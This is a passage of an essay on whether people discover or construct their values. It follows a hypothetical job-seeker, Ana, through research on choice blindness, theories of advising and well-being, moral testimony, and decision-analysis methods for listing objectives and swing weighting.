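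Ana might say on Monday that she would need another 10,000 a year to give up her weekday evenings, and on Thursday that she would need 30,000. She may have cared about her relationship just as much on both days and had no idea how to express that as a salary, so her adviser should not conclude that it mattered three times as much to her by Thursday.

The 0.94 correlation is between the averages of two groups of different people, so it shows that a population's concerns are orderly, but not that any one person would repeat her own answers. This defence also doesn't explain the road safety result. People in that experiment did more than misuse an unfamiliar scale, because the weight they gave to lives relative to money changed with the task. Ana needs to know how much weight she gives one thing she cares about relative to another, and the evidence that values are constructed is strongest for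 such trade-offs.

### Defending choices they did not make

Ana might hope to get round these problems by giving reasons for her answers. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of each person's fifteen trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

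People noticed immediately in only 13% of these trials, and in at most 26% when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. The rest explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. One participant mentioned liking earrings, although the woman originally chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

It may not matter much which of two strangers someone finds more attractive, and a slight preference is easy to forget. But Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) found something similar with moral questions. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements before discussing the answers with them. In the discussion, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

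An adviser has more reason to worry that people may later adopt views wrongly attributed to them. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly altered some of people's answers to political questions, and people corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, people's answers on the same issues had moved towards the false ones. They moved considerably further if people had given arguments for the false answer than if they had only confirmed it. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 had the same result.

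Suppose Ana's adviser summarizes their conversation and mistakenly writes that she cares more about variety at work than about salary. She may accept this and, if he asks why, give excellent reasons for it. By their next meeting, she may have come to care more about variety. An AI system that writes such summaries could mislead her in the same way. An easy safeguard is for the adviser to keep her exact words and read them back to her before asking for reasons.

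These experiments are evidence against the idea that people learn their values simply by looking inward, but they do not show that people had no values to discover. In the political experiments, people corrected half the alterations, and some who left alterations uncorrected may have trusted a printed form more than their own memory.

Not every preference formed in this way lasts, either. Dan Simon and his colleagues studied people choosing between two job offers that differed in features such as salary, commute and office. When the researchers gave one job a more attractive location, people leaned towards it and also began to think better of its other features and worse of its rival's. They had made the decision easier by changing how much they cared about the commute. Simon and colleagues (2008) then asked whether such changes would persist. They found that the changes faded, and called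 this the "transience" of constructed preferences. They pointed out that persistence might be unwelcome, because a person who had talked herself into enjoying a long commute would carry this into every later decision that involved one.

Ana could take some comfort from this, but it also suggests how she could be misled. On the day she decides, the features of the job she has chosen may seem to fit together unusually well. They may seem to fit less well a week later, when she is already looking for a flat.

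### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

People can also mislead themselves without any trickery. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1993) let women at a university choose a poster to take home. Two of the posters reproduced paintings by Monet and van Gogh, and three were humorous. Before choosing, some of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about something unrelated. Of the women who analysed their reasons, 36% took a humorous poster, compared with 5% of the others. About three weeks later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

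Wilson's explanation is that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. It is easy to say that a cat picture is funny, and harder to say what is good about a painting of irises. A person who looks for reasons finds the ones she can express, adopts the attitude they support, and chooses by it. Later her original preference returns, but she still has the cat picture she chose.

This is some of the better evidence that preferences are found. If the women had made up a preference when they were asked to choose, the analysis would have had no earlier liking to distort, and they would have had no reason to be less satisfied later. But the experiment used posters, and a woman can tell how much she likes a poster by looking at it. Ana can't judge five years in another city that way. She also has many facts to keep track of, and writing helps with those.

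Ana's adviser should still ask for her reasons. But he might ask for her reaction before she has explained anything, and compare it with what she says an hour later. If her reasons favour the job but she still feels flat about it, the flatness may come from something she has trouble putting into words.

### Broad values over the years

Most of these experiments are about bets, products and posters. People give much steadier answers when psychologists ask about general values such as honesty, security or achievement. Milton Rokeach, who developed one of the first widely used surveys of values, asked people to rank 18 values, such as freedom, family security and an exciting life, by importance. When people repeated the exercise more than a year later, the typical correlation between a person's two rankings was about 0.7.

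More recent studies mostly use questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years. Those who cared more than others about a given value at the start usually still did at the end. This differs slightly from the stability Rokeach found, which was in the order of a person's own values. Both results would be unlikely if people invented their values afresh for each questionnaire.

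Values can be stable and still change. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues measured migrants' values before and after they moved from Russia to Finland, and found that some had shifted. A new city and a more demanding job could also change what Ana cares about, even though she is not changing countries. The values an adviser helps her describe at 38 may therefore differ from the ones she holds later.

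Baron and Leshner studied values that people call absolute, meaning they would never trade them for anything else, and found that challenges could lead people to accept some trade-offs. But they add that someone who merely acts against such a value may regret it and still hold the value.

The steady answers also rarely settle a decision. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* surveyed about 800 patients in family practices about their care at the end of life. The median patient gave 10 out of 10 both to living as long as possible and to being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Doctors often can't provide both, and the importance people gave to some of the values had little to do with the treatment they said they wanted. Ana might give full marks to both her relationship and her work, this year and next, and be no closer to a decision.

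Most of this evidence fits the distinction between lasting values and more changeable preferences. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* draws the same distinction in its review of how people decide on behalf of others. Ana can probably discover that she cares about both her partner and her work, but how much of one she would give up for the other is more likely something she settles while deciding.

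### Asking again, in a different way

An adviser can test which parts of Ana's answer she already had by asking her again later, using a different method. If several fair methods give the same answer on different occasions, she is more likely to have had it before he first asked.

In a fair method, the adviser does not hint at a right answer or suggest a starting number, and he describes both options in equal detail. The method also has to cover what matters to Ana, which is hard because people often leave out objectives they would recognise as important if someone mentioned them. The methods should differ in the ways the experiments show to be important. On one day, Ana could choose outright between going and staying. On another, she could say what changes to the job would make the options equally attractive. She could also describe an ordinary Tuesday in each life and say which she would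 rather have. The adviser should wait a week or two between these meetings, so that any shift in her views to fit a recent decision has time to fade, and he shouldn't show her what she said before.

If Ana's answers agree, her adviser still has to consider other explanations. Ariely's students gave orderly answers after an arbitrary start, so agreement is weak evidence that she already held the value if every method starts from the same arbitrary number. She may also remember her earlier answers and want to be consistent. Or she may have committed herself between meetings, in which case Chang would say that the answer is now truly hers, although she did not have it before.

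A person's answers can also conflict because she understood the questions differently. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, note that people add details to a sketchy question to make it real enough to answer, and ignore details in a rich one to make it manageable. When Ana priced her weekday evenings, she may have imagined losing them for a year, and when she chose outright, she may have imagined losing them for good. The adviser should ask what she had in mind before he decides that her preferences are unstable.

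Suppose Ana had the same thing in mind each time, and still favours staying when she chooses and going when she works with figures. If this happens again a fortnight later, each method is producing its own answer, as Slovic would expect, and averaging the two would only produce a third. The adviser can show Ana both answers and ask which question was closer to the one she faces. If her answers vary without a pattern, even when he repeats the same method, she may have no settled preference, or the options may be on a par. A change in one direction as she learns more suggests that she is discovering a value or growing into one. *Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative*, a plan for a study of patients with advanced cancer, notes that treatment preferences change in this way, with patients far more likely to move from aggressive treatment towards comfort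 than in the other direction.

Researchers have rarely carried out the whole test on decisions like Ana's. *Mind the gap* used two methods to measure the weight that men with prostate cancer gave to different treatment outcomes, after diagnosis but before they chose a treatment. The results of the two methods were only modestly correlated. The paper adds that nobody had yet studied how consistent such weights are over a long period. Better methods might agree more closely. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* taught people a more deliberate way to weigh considerations before they applied it to a real problem. Their weights seemed free of the tendency to overweight the most prominent consideration, but only two people took part, both managers of oyster habitats.

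The test takes time, and the firm may want an answer by Friday, but Ana would learn something even from trying two methods on two evenings. If on Tuesday she chooses to stay, and on Thursday she puts a higher price on going than on staying, her adviser should not pick the answer he prefers and tell her that it is what she really wanted.

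## How far may an adviser challenge what someone values?

An adviser who thinks Ana cares too much about prestige could tell her so, and she might be grateful, because she suspects it herself. But if he told her that evenings with her partner matter less than she believes, she could fairly ask how he knew and what business it was of his.

### Four kinds of doctor

Doctors often face the same problem. Ezekiel Emanuel and Linda Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) describes four idealised kinds of doctor, who differ mainly in what they assume about a patient's values.

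An *informative* doctor assumes that the patient has definite values and knows them, so she lacks only facts. He supplies the facts and carries out whatever she chooses, without recommending anything. An *interpretive* doctor thinks her values may be vague, conflicting and only partly understood. He helps her work out what they are and which treatment fits them, but he doesn't judge them. A *deliberative* doctor thinks that discussing her values may lead her to change them. He tells her which health-related values he considers most worth having and tries to persuade her, though the decision remains hers. A *paternalistic* doctor assumes that he and the patient share objective standards of what is best, so he can decide what is good for her without asking her much. He expects her to thank him eventually.

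The Emanuels imagine what four kinds of doctor would say to a woman of 43 with early breast cancer, who has recently divorced and gone back to work. If she has an operation that spares the breast, the evidence supports radiation afterwards but is mixed on chemotherapy. The informative doctor reports the survival figures and offers to find out more. The interpretive doctor says she seems to want to fight the cancer but also to keep a healthy self-image and some time outside hospital. He thinks this points to radiation without chemotherapy, and asks whether he has understood her. The deliberative doctor recommends that she join a trial of chemotherapy, partly for the excellent care and partly because she would be helping women who fall ill later. He adds that he has no part in the trial. The paternalistic doctor tells her that a few months of hardship are worth the possible extra years.

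Ana's adviser could behave like any of them. An informative adviser would only find out about the hours and the rents. An interpretive one might say that she seems to want demanding work that leaves her evenings free, and ask if that is right. A deliberative adviser would tell her that he thinks a shared life deserves more of her than prestige does, and explain why. A paternalistic one might dwell on the long hours and not mention the interesting projects, so that she stays where he thinks she belongs.

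These differences partly correspond to the disagreement about wisdom. An informative adviser needs to know only the means to a person's ends. An interpretive adviser helps the person specify those ends, and a deliberative adviser claims to know something about what is worth valuing.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative doctor. They object to the informative model mainly because people are often unsure what they want and can also have "second-order desires", which are desires about what to desire. Ana has one if she wishes she cared less about impressing people. The Emanuels think a person is autonomous only if she can assess her desires in this way and change them. They think she often needs to do this with someone who knows her well, and the informative doctor doesn't help her do it.

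"Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship" finds the interpretive model too restrictive, because it would not let a doctor tell a smoker with high cholesterol that he ought to value his health more. Doctors say such things constantly, and most people expect them to. An interpretive doctor with ten minutes and little training in this kind of conversation may also unknowingly describe his own priorities as the patient's, and she may be too overwhelmed to object. The experiments in which people defended answers they had never given make this worry more serious. The deliberative doctor at least presents his opinion as his own, so the patient knows what she is agreeing or disagreeing with.

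But the deliberative doctor has no special knowledge of how much health matters compared with everything else. Another doctor might urge different values on the same patient, so her treatment could depend on which doctor she saw. Many patients also come for treatment, not a moral discussion. The Emanuels reply that patients already choose doctors partly for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who orders few tests. They also distinguish persuading from imposing, and cite Plato's contrast between a doctor who gives orders to slaves and one who treats free people by talking with them until they agree. Both replies assume that the patient can disagree or go elsewhere, which a frightened patient with only one hospital nearby may be unable to do.

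The deliberative model is also harder to apply to Ana because a decision about where to live and work affects almost everything she cares about. The model limits a doctor to values that affect the patient's illness or its treatment, so he should not discuss her religion or marriage unless they are relevant to it. The Emanuels suggest that the model largely suits lawyers, religious mentors and teachers too. A lawyer can stay within the matter he was hired for, but Ana's adviser would have no obvious limit on which of her values to discuss if he took up the deliberative role.

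He doesn't have to play the same role throughout. Emanuel and Emanuel allow for exceptions, one of which resembles Ana's case. A woman of 65 has firmly decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia returns. It returns a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, and she is torn. They think the interpretive approach is probably right for her, because her values are clear and the only difficulty is that they conflict. Ana's values conflict in much the same way when she weighs her work against her relationship, so her adviser has little reason to tell her which to care about more. On prestige, she has invited him to go further. If he tells her that she overvalues it, she will want to know what standard he is using.

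### What a fully informed Ana would want

He might answer that Ana herself would agree with him if she knew enough. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose definition Loeb (1995) quotes, develops this idea into a theory that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he could look at his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and without any mistakes in reasoning. The wording "want himself to want" matters because a fully informed Ana wouldn't want to visit the other city to find out what it is like, since she would already know, but she might well want the real Ana to visit it. The philosopher Connie Rosati (1995) calls this and similar theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts of a person's good, and traces them to Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century.

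People often change what they want when they learn more, and Loeb observes that the later desire can seem like progress brought about by the information. If Ana loses interest in the job when she hears that her future manager bullies people, few people would say her earlier wish was a better guide to her good. An ideal-adviser theory therefore explains how she could be wrong about her good without judging her by anyone else's tastes.

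One of the two objections by Rosati that Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her article is that a person may have no reason to care what her ideal adviser wants. For example, a woman who lacks empathy may freely point out her friends' faults. Her ideal adviser must be able to feel for them to know fully how much this hurts them, but the woman can't, so the advice may not move her. Similarly, if she hated chocolate, she wouldn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her was obsessed with it.

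In most theories of this kind, the ideal adviser's responses *make* something good rather than track a fact that was already there, according to a passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, an online discussion of such theories. Railton's defenders therefore can't simply reply that the adviser sees more clearly what is good for someone, as a doctor with a sharper X-ray sees a fracture. Rosati complains that these theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, offers a better reply by counting those ideals among her motives. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, she already has a reason to listen to someone who knows what kindness requires. But Rosati's objection still stands if she has no such ideal.

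Rosati also objects that there could not be an ideal adviser at all. Anyone can try liquorice ice cream and peach ice cream and say which she prefers, because eating one doesn't change her taste for the other. But suppose someone has to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolutely ignoring them. Each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others, and only a certain sort of person could fully appreciate it. To fully appreciate both, an adviser would have to change her character so completely between them that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

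The philosopher David Sobel (1994) asks how anyone could acquire all this experience. The ideal Ana might live each possible life in turn, but ten years at the firm would affect how she experienced the next ten years at home, so her verdict could depend on the order. She might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is hard to say what someone with so many sets of memories would be like. She might give different verdicts at different stages. She might also have known lives so perfect that she thought the real Ana would be better off dead. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general complaint that these theories remove limitations that do much to shape how people value things.

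*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online discussion of whether a machine could work out what a person would want if she knew more, contains several replies to Sobel. One commenter denies that an ideal adviser must live a life to judge it. A man addicted to heroin may think heroin is wonderful, but most people would not want his enthusiasm to count in its favour. On this view, the ideal Ana would know how she would feel in each life, but would judge those feelings by the values she has now. She also wouldn't conclude that the real Ana is better off dead, because she could see how much joy a modest improvement would bring the real Ana. If several informed versions of Ana still disagreed, they could vote. Another commenter asks why a vote should settle what is good for one person, when few people think voting settles what is good for a group.

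The reply about heroin raises a problem. Railton requires the knowledge to be vivid, but if Paul is right that some experiences can't be known from a description, an adviser who hasn't lived a particular life won't know everything about it. The ideal Ana would then know less than the theory requires.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that an ideal adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply to someone who knows everything about her options, but not to a theory that asks what a person would want if she knew everything she is *capable* of knowing. He suspects Rosati might accept such a theory. She herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is not in emotional distress and is aware of the available information.

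This weaker standard is also the only one Ana's adviser could use. He can't consult a version of her who has lived every life, and if he claims to speak for one, he is probably reporting what he would want in her place. But he can find out what is known about the firm, tell her, wait until she has slept, and see whether she still wants the job. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on theories of this kind, lists several ways to improve a person's point of view, including full information, vivid imagination, prolonged reflection and the removal of biases. The essay concludes in its opening part that "ultimately, it's on you," and if these methods lead Ana to different conclusions, she has to decide which to trust.

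### Criticism from within a person's own values

Tiberius also starts from a person's own point of view and improves it, but she does not appeal to full information, which she thinks has proved alienating at best. In her value fulfilment theory, people's lives go well to the extent that they fulfil their values over the long term, provided those values are appropriate. According to a review of her 2018 book, *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, appropriate values must suit people's desires and emotions, and people must endorse them on reflection and be able to fulfil them together over time.

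Each condition gives an adviser a way to criticise a value without relying on his own values. He can ask Ana whether prestige has ever made her happy for more than a day, which is a question about her emotions. He can also ask whether she would be proud to explain to her partner why it matters to her, and what else she would have time for if she pursued it. Fabian (2023), in *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, adds ideas from psychology, including that people make their self-worth depend on particular things. If Ana's self-respect depends on what her old classmates think, the adviser may need to talk about that before she can consider prestige calmly.

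The condition that values be fulfilled together does not require a person with conflicting values to drop one. Tiberius imagines Bob, who values both his work and his family and never has enough time for either. He might get more of what he cares about by doing moderately well at both than by excelling at one. Working all the time probably wouldn't even make him excel at work, because the returns would diminish and his health would suffer. An adviser who noticed Ana's conflict between love and work would be making a mistake by telling her to choose one, because she too might get more of what she cares about by pursuing both.

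A harsher example is a woman with anorexia who values being thin above everything else. That value conflicts with her physical and mental health, and even with staying alive, which she must do to fulfil any value. An adviser could tell her that it is bad for her, without claiming that thinness is worthless, by pointing to other things she cares about and how pursuing thinness harms them.

The person who spends her days counting blades of grass is harder to criticise in this way. If she is lonely or neglects her health, an adviser can start with what she loses by counting. But suppose she enjoys it, endorses it after careful thought, is healthy enough to continue, and wants nothing else. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tiberius's theory implies that such a life could go well for her. The theory explains why counting grass would be bad for almost everyone, since almost everyone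 wants friends and gets bored, but it doesn't rule out exceptions.

This seems tolerable for grass but less so for slavery. Suppose a woman has adapted to life as a slave and now values serving her owners. An adviser can apply Tiberius's conditions to her case. She may say she is content but feel a flash of anger when she sees someone else walk away from an insult, which suggests that the value doesn't suit her emotions. Or she may value her service because her owners told her that nobody outside would feed her, and stop valuing it when she learns that this is false. Most people who have adapted to oppression probably have feelings or beliefs of this kind. But oppression can also remove them, and the more of them it has removed, the less an adviser has to appeal to. Someone who thinks that slavery would still be bad for this woman has to appeal to something other than her values, as defenders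 of the knowledge view are willing to do.

The opposite danger is that an adviser will challenge too much. Whenever he disapproves of one of Ana's values, he can tell himself that she would give it up if she reflected longer. He would then be imposing his own standard while claiming to use hers, much like the interpretive doctor who misreads a patient. He can guard against this by naming something specific she already cares about that the value interferes with, and by accepting her answer if she sees no conflict.

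A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two further difficulties. A depressed person may value nothing, and so have no unfulfilled values, yet her life is plainly going badly. The reviewer suggests that people have an emotional need to care about something, and that her life goes badly because she isn't meeting it. That is plausible, but it makes part of her good depend on her nature rather than her values. The second difficulty concerns Dahlia, Tiberius's example of a woman who gives all her time and money to fighting climate change. Tiberius wants to say that Dahlia sacrifices her well-being, because she gives up long-term fulfilment for what she values most at the moment. The reviewer doubts this, since Dahlia might be unable to live with herself if she did anything else, in which case she is living as well by her own values as her circumstances allow.

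Ana's friends could disagree about her in the same way. If she turns down the job for her partner's sake, one may tell her she is sacrificing herself and another that she is doing what she most wants. An adviser who wants to challenge her decision should ask what she expects to feel about it in five years, rather than assume that a choice made for someone else must be bad for her.

### When a friend should speak

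An adviser may be right that one of Ana's values is bad for her, but that doesn't necessarily mean he should say so. Tiberius divides the difficulties helpers face into two kinds, which she calls the informational and interpersonal challenges in her later book.

The informational challenge is that a helper may not know the person well enough. In *Benefitting Friends and Idealized Theories of Well-Being* (2013), a talk published by the University of Oxford, Tiberius notes that theories like hers can imply that helping someone means disregarding that person's own opinion of what is good for them. She adds that the helper may know no more about the person's ideal self than the person does. She recommends learning more, being cautious, and starting from values that nearly everyone has, such as health, friendship, close family ties and security. Ana's adviser can safely assume that she doesn't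 want to be ill or alone, but not that she wants to be promoted.

Even a friend who knows everything he needs to know to help will hurt people and lose their trust if he criticises too much, and they will not come to him when things go wrong. Success can also be worth something when the value behind it is poor. If Ana took the job to impress people, she would probably still enjoy doing it well.

In *Helping Friends*, Tiberius describes a friend she calls Liam, who is about to marry a controlling and unappreciative man. She argues that different people can help him in different ways. His therapist knows his situation and has experience of how people change, so she can be blunt. His mother has never really accepted that he is gay, so he will suspect her motives whatever she says, and she will probably help most by saying nothing. His friends might find a way to talk with him about how the relationship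 affects other things he values.

Tiberius lists four conditions under which it can make sense to discount or override a person's values for her own sake. The values must harm her, she must be capable of changing them, the helper must have the right kind of relationship with her, and he must be in a good position to judge these things. The right kind of relationship depends on intimacy, trust, tact and how intertwined their lives are. A divorced couple may know each other better than anyone else does and still be unable to advise each other, because neither trusts the other's motives. Many parents can be trusted completely but still see their daughter as she was at fifteen. A therapist may need less intimacy than a friend because she has professional knowledge. The conditions become stricter as the helper does more, so giving advice takes less justification than withdrawing support or using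 force.

A friend who stays with a violent partner and puts her children at risk may meet all four conditions. Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church condemns homosexuality, probably does not. Tiberius's first thought would be to persuade him to join another church, but he may believe he would be damned for switching, or care less about romance than she supposes. He might also conclude from her suggestion that she has never understood his faith, and lose one of the few people he can talk to.

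Nothing Ana values is harming her as seriously as that, so nobody has grounds to override her. Many people could still offer her criticism. Her partner knows her best and will have to live with the result, but wants her to stay, and she will allow for that when her partner talks about prestige. A former colleague has no stake in the decision but hardly knows what her evenings at home are like. Her adviser falls somewhere between them. He should tell her early if he has any stake in the outcome, as the deliberative doctor did about the trial, because she can't judge his criticism properly without knowing why he might be making it.

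### Being told what matters

Suppose the adviser is right about prestige, and Ana believes him only because he is usually right about such things. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys reasons for thinking that people should not take someone's word on moral questions. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or it may be impossible to pass it on by telling. Trusting others on these questions may be bad for a person's character. Or people may have a duty to gain and use moral understanding, which involves grasping *why* something is right or wrong.

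One of Hills's examples is Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Eleanor may now have a true belief, but she doesn't know what makes it true, so she will have to ask again about eating fish. Ana would have a similar problem if she merely accepted that she overvalues prestige. She couldn't tell whether the same criticism applied to her wish to excel at her work, or to a grander job title two years later.

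Ana's problem is in one way worse than Eleanor's. Eleanor can stop eating meat on her friend's word, but Tiberius holds that valuing something involves feelings and desires as well as judgement. Ana could believe her adviser and still feel a thrill whenever she imagined telling her old classmates about the job, in which case he would have given her an opinion about her values without changing them.

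Someone who accepts all this about understanding can still take advice. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a short philosophical blog post, distinguishes the claim that people should not *settle* for moral beliefs acquired from others from the claim that they should not rely on such beliefs at all. The value of understanding supports only the first claim. Ana could accept her adviser's view for now, act on it if she has to decide soon, and keep asking him why he holds it. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to a speaker from cooperating with one, and argues that cooperative testimony can be a source of moral understanding.

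*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) goes further and argues that relying on others about moral questions is no more suspect than relying on them about anything else. Sliwa describes a couple, Tom and Sara, who wonder whether it would be fair to ask his richer parents to pay more towards their wedding than hers. Because they would benefit if it were fair, they have reason to distrust their own judgement, so they ask a friend. Others may also be better at recognising unfairness, which Sliwa compares with reading X-rays, a skill people learn by looking at many of them. Someone who grew up with several siblings may have had more practice.

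Hills accepts that people may take moral advice, because she thinks a person who takes advice scrutinizes it and uses it to guide her own reflection, whereas a person who relies on testimony just believes what she hears. Sliwa doubts that the distinction is so sharp. If a normally reliable doctor told her to take cyanide for a headache, she would not just believe him, so even ordinary testimony calls for some scrutiny. More reflection can also make things worse. If two people ask a friend for moral advice because they fear they are biased, the same bias may lead them to explain away the answer.

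In *A plea for moral deference*, Sliwa rejects the assumption that there is something wrong with moral deference itself, and thinks the examples that make it look bad are troubling for other reasons. A man who sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth a ruined suit is alarming because he doesn't already know the answer. Given that he doesn't, he is right to phone. Maria, who has so little confidence that she lets her husband make all her moral decisions, has stopped deciding for herself, and it would be just as troubling if she let him choose all her clothes and meals. Eleanor, who takes a friend's word on eating meat, goes wrong because thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about it, and she would have come away with the opposite belief if she had asked a different friend.

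Sliwa's account of Eleanor's mistake applies to only some of Ana's questions. Sensible people disagree about whether a career matters more than a shared life, as Ana's aunt and her old teacher do, so one adviser's word is a poor reason to believe either answer. But she might ask her adviser a much narrower question, whether it is fair to give her partner until Friday to decide about moving. Because she wants the job, she is badly placed to answer that herself. If he says it isn't fair, she should probably ask the firm for more time rather than look for reasons why her case is different.

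## Listing and weighing what matters

Suppose the firm gives Ana another two weeks to decide. An adviser with no opinion about how much her career should matter could still help her, because she may have forgotten some things she cares about and may not know how much each matters in this choice. Decision analysts have a procedure for both problems. Before discussing her options, they ask what she wants from the decision and why she wants it, to tell ends from means. They then choose a measure for each end, ask her how much the differences between the options matter, add up her answers, and compare the result with her own judgement.

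### Objectives before options

Ralph Keeney (2021), a decision analyst, thinks people usually start in the wrong place, by taking the first solution that comes to mind and looking for another only if it wouldn't solve the problem. He recommends *value-focused thinking*, in which a person works out what she wants to achieve and then looks for ways to achieve it. *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the example of air pollution standards. People who develop these standards usually compare the levels of various air pollutants, but if they asked members of the public what they cared about, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

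Ana's decision began with an option, the firm's job offer. If she compares the two jobs only on what the offer letter mentions, she will think about salary, title and holidays. If she starts with what she wants from the next few years, she may think of options nobody has offered, such as working from home for part of the week. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, better options are among the greatest benefits of starting with values. People can still go back and forth between values and options, since looking at an option may remind them of something they want.

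Analysts call each thing a person hopes to achieve by a decision an *objective*. Objectives are narrower than values. Ana values her relationship whatever she is deciding. For this decision, she has made that value more specific by setting the objective "keep our weekday evenings."

### What people leave off the list

The procedure relies on people being able to say what they want. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested this and found that people left out about half of the objectives they later called relevant. In the first of three studies, 62 business students imagined choosing a business school again and wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then ticked the ones that mattered on a prepared list of 28, and marked which of these they had already written down. On average, they had written down 6.0 of the ticked objectives and missed 7.6. 71% had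 missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest.

The students might have ranked their own ideas highly because they remembered having them, so in the second study the researchers waited a week before asking for the ranking. This time 35% of the students had missed the objective they ranked first.

In both earlier studies, the students had already chosen a school. The third study followed 28 students who were choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through, and they could consult other people. On average, they still missed 7.9 relevant objectives and thought of only 6.8. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had thought of themselves.

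Bond and colleagues add a case from business. Keeney interviewed 12 executives of a new software company for about an hour each, then sent each of them a written list of their objectives to correct. He combined the lists into 39 objectives, and the executives agreed that these expressed what the company wanted. On average, each executive had mentioned only 36% of them. But some may have accepted a colleague's objective for the sake of a common plan, rather than because they recognised it as one they had forgotten.

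The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that people decide worse when they leave objectives out. The harm probably depends on what is missing. If Ana forgets that she wants a good dentist, it won't matter, because she can find one in either city. But if she forgets something she wants that only one city offers, she may choose the wrong city.

### Prompts that bring out more

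Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for ways to help people list more of their objectives in later experiments, reported in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*. They first asked students why they had left so much off their lists. About half of those who gave usable answers said they had thought too narrowly, for instance by concentrating on a few aspects of the choice, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough.

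The largest experiment had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship. They listed 6.39 on average, and the researchers then asked them for more in one of six ways. Students who were told to review their lists added only 0.55 objectives. Students who first read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives, and that most can add more without much extra effort, added 2.77. When the researchers also asked for at least three, six or nine more, students added 3.08, 3.90 and 4.87. Some students received the same message with four headings to think under, such as "tangible benefits". They added 3.56, which was not reliably more than with the message alone.

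Examples did not help students in another of the experiments. Students choosing a business school received four sample objectives, three of which were about reputation or ranking. They later ticked an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who received no help. The researchers suggest that the examples may have fixed students' attention on similar objectives. If Ana's adviser begins by telling her that people in her position often think about promotion and pension rights, she may list more career concerns and fewer of any other kind.

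Bond and colleagues therefore recommend that a person make a list alone, try to roughly double it, and only then use headings, ask friends what they would consider, or read a list that somebody else has prepared.

### Working out what each difference is worth

Suppose Ana's adviser skips the challenge and works from her first list: evenings with her partner, better pay, more interesting work and a home near a station. He asks why each matters. She wants to live near a station so that she can be home by seven and spend the evening with her partner. The station is therefore a means to those evenings. It may help her think of options, but if she gives points to both, she will count the evenings twice.

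If an adviser kept asking why, Ana might say that the evenings matter because they are part of a good life, but "a good life" is too general to help her compare two cities. Analysts look for what they call *fundamental objectives*, which are ends for the present decision but need not be final ends. For one person, learning more is a fundamental objective in choosing a course, while for another it is only a way to earn more.

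Next, Ana needs a measure for each objective. She can count weekday evenings at home and compare salaries. For interest, she might estimate how many days a week she would spend on projects she would choose herself. A measure is only a stand-in for the objective. In an example from Gregory and colleagues, an analyst might measure a polluted shore's attractiveness by the number of dead fish per acre of beach, although people who like beaches care about more than that.

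How much pay matters to Ana depends on the size of the difference. She might care more about pay than about interesting work if the new job paid twice as much, and less if it paid slightly more. The adviser should therefore use *swing weighting*, which asks about particular differences, rather than simply ask how important pay is. Ana imagines a life with the worse outcome on every objective: no weekday evenings with her partner, her present salary and her present work. If she could change only one of these to the better outcome, she would choose the evenings, so they get 100 points. She thinks earning 30,000 more a year would be worth 60% as much, so she gives it 60. More interesting work gets 50.

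To compare any number of options, the adviser would score each from 0 to 1 on every objective, multiply each score by that objective's share of the points, and add up the results. With three objectives, the formula is

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃,

where each v is the option's score on one objective and each w is that objective's share of the points, so the shares add up to 1. Ana has only two options, and each has the better outcome (1) or the worse one (0) on every objective. Moving therefore gets the points for pay and interest, 110 out of 210, or 0.52. Staying gets the 100 points for the evenings, or 0.48.

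A third option might do better than either. Suppose the firm lets her work from home often enough to keep half of the evenings, but pays her only 24,000 more and improves her work 80% as much as the original offer would. If half of the evenings are worth half as much to her as all of them, this option scores 50 + 48 + 40 = 138 points out of 210, or 0.66. The firm may refuse, but she has a good reason to ask.

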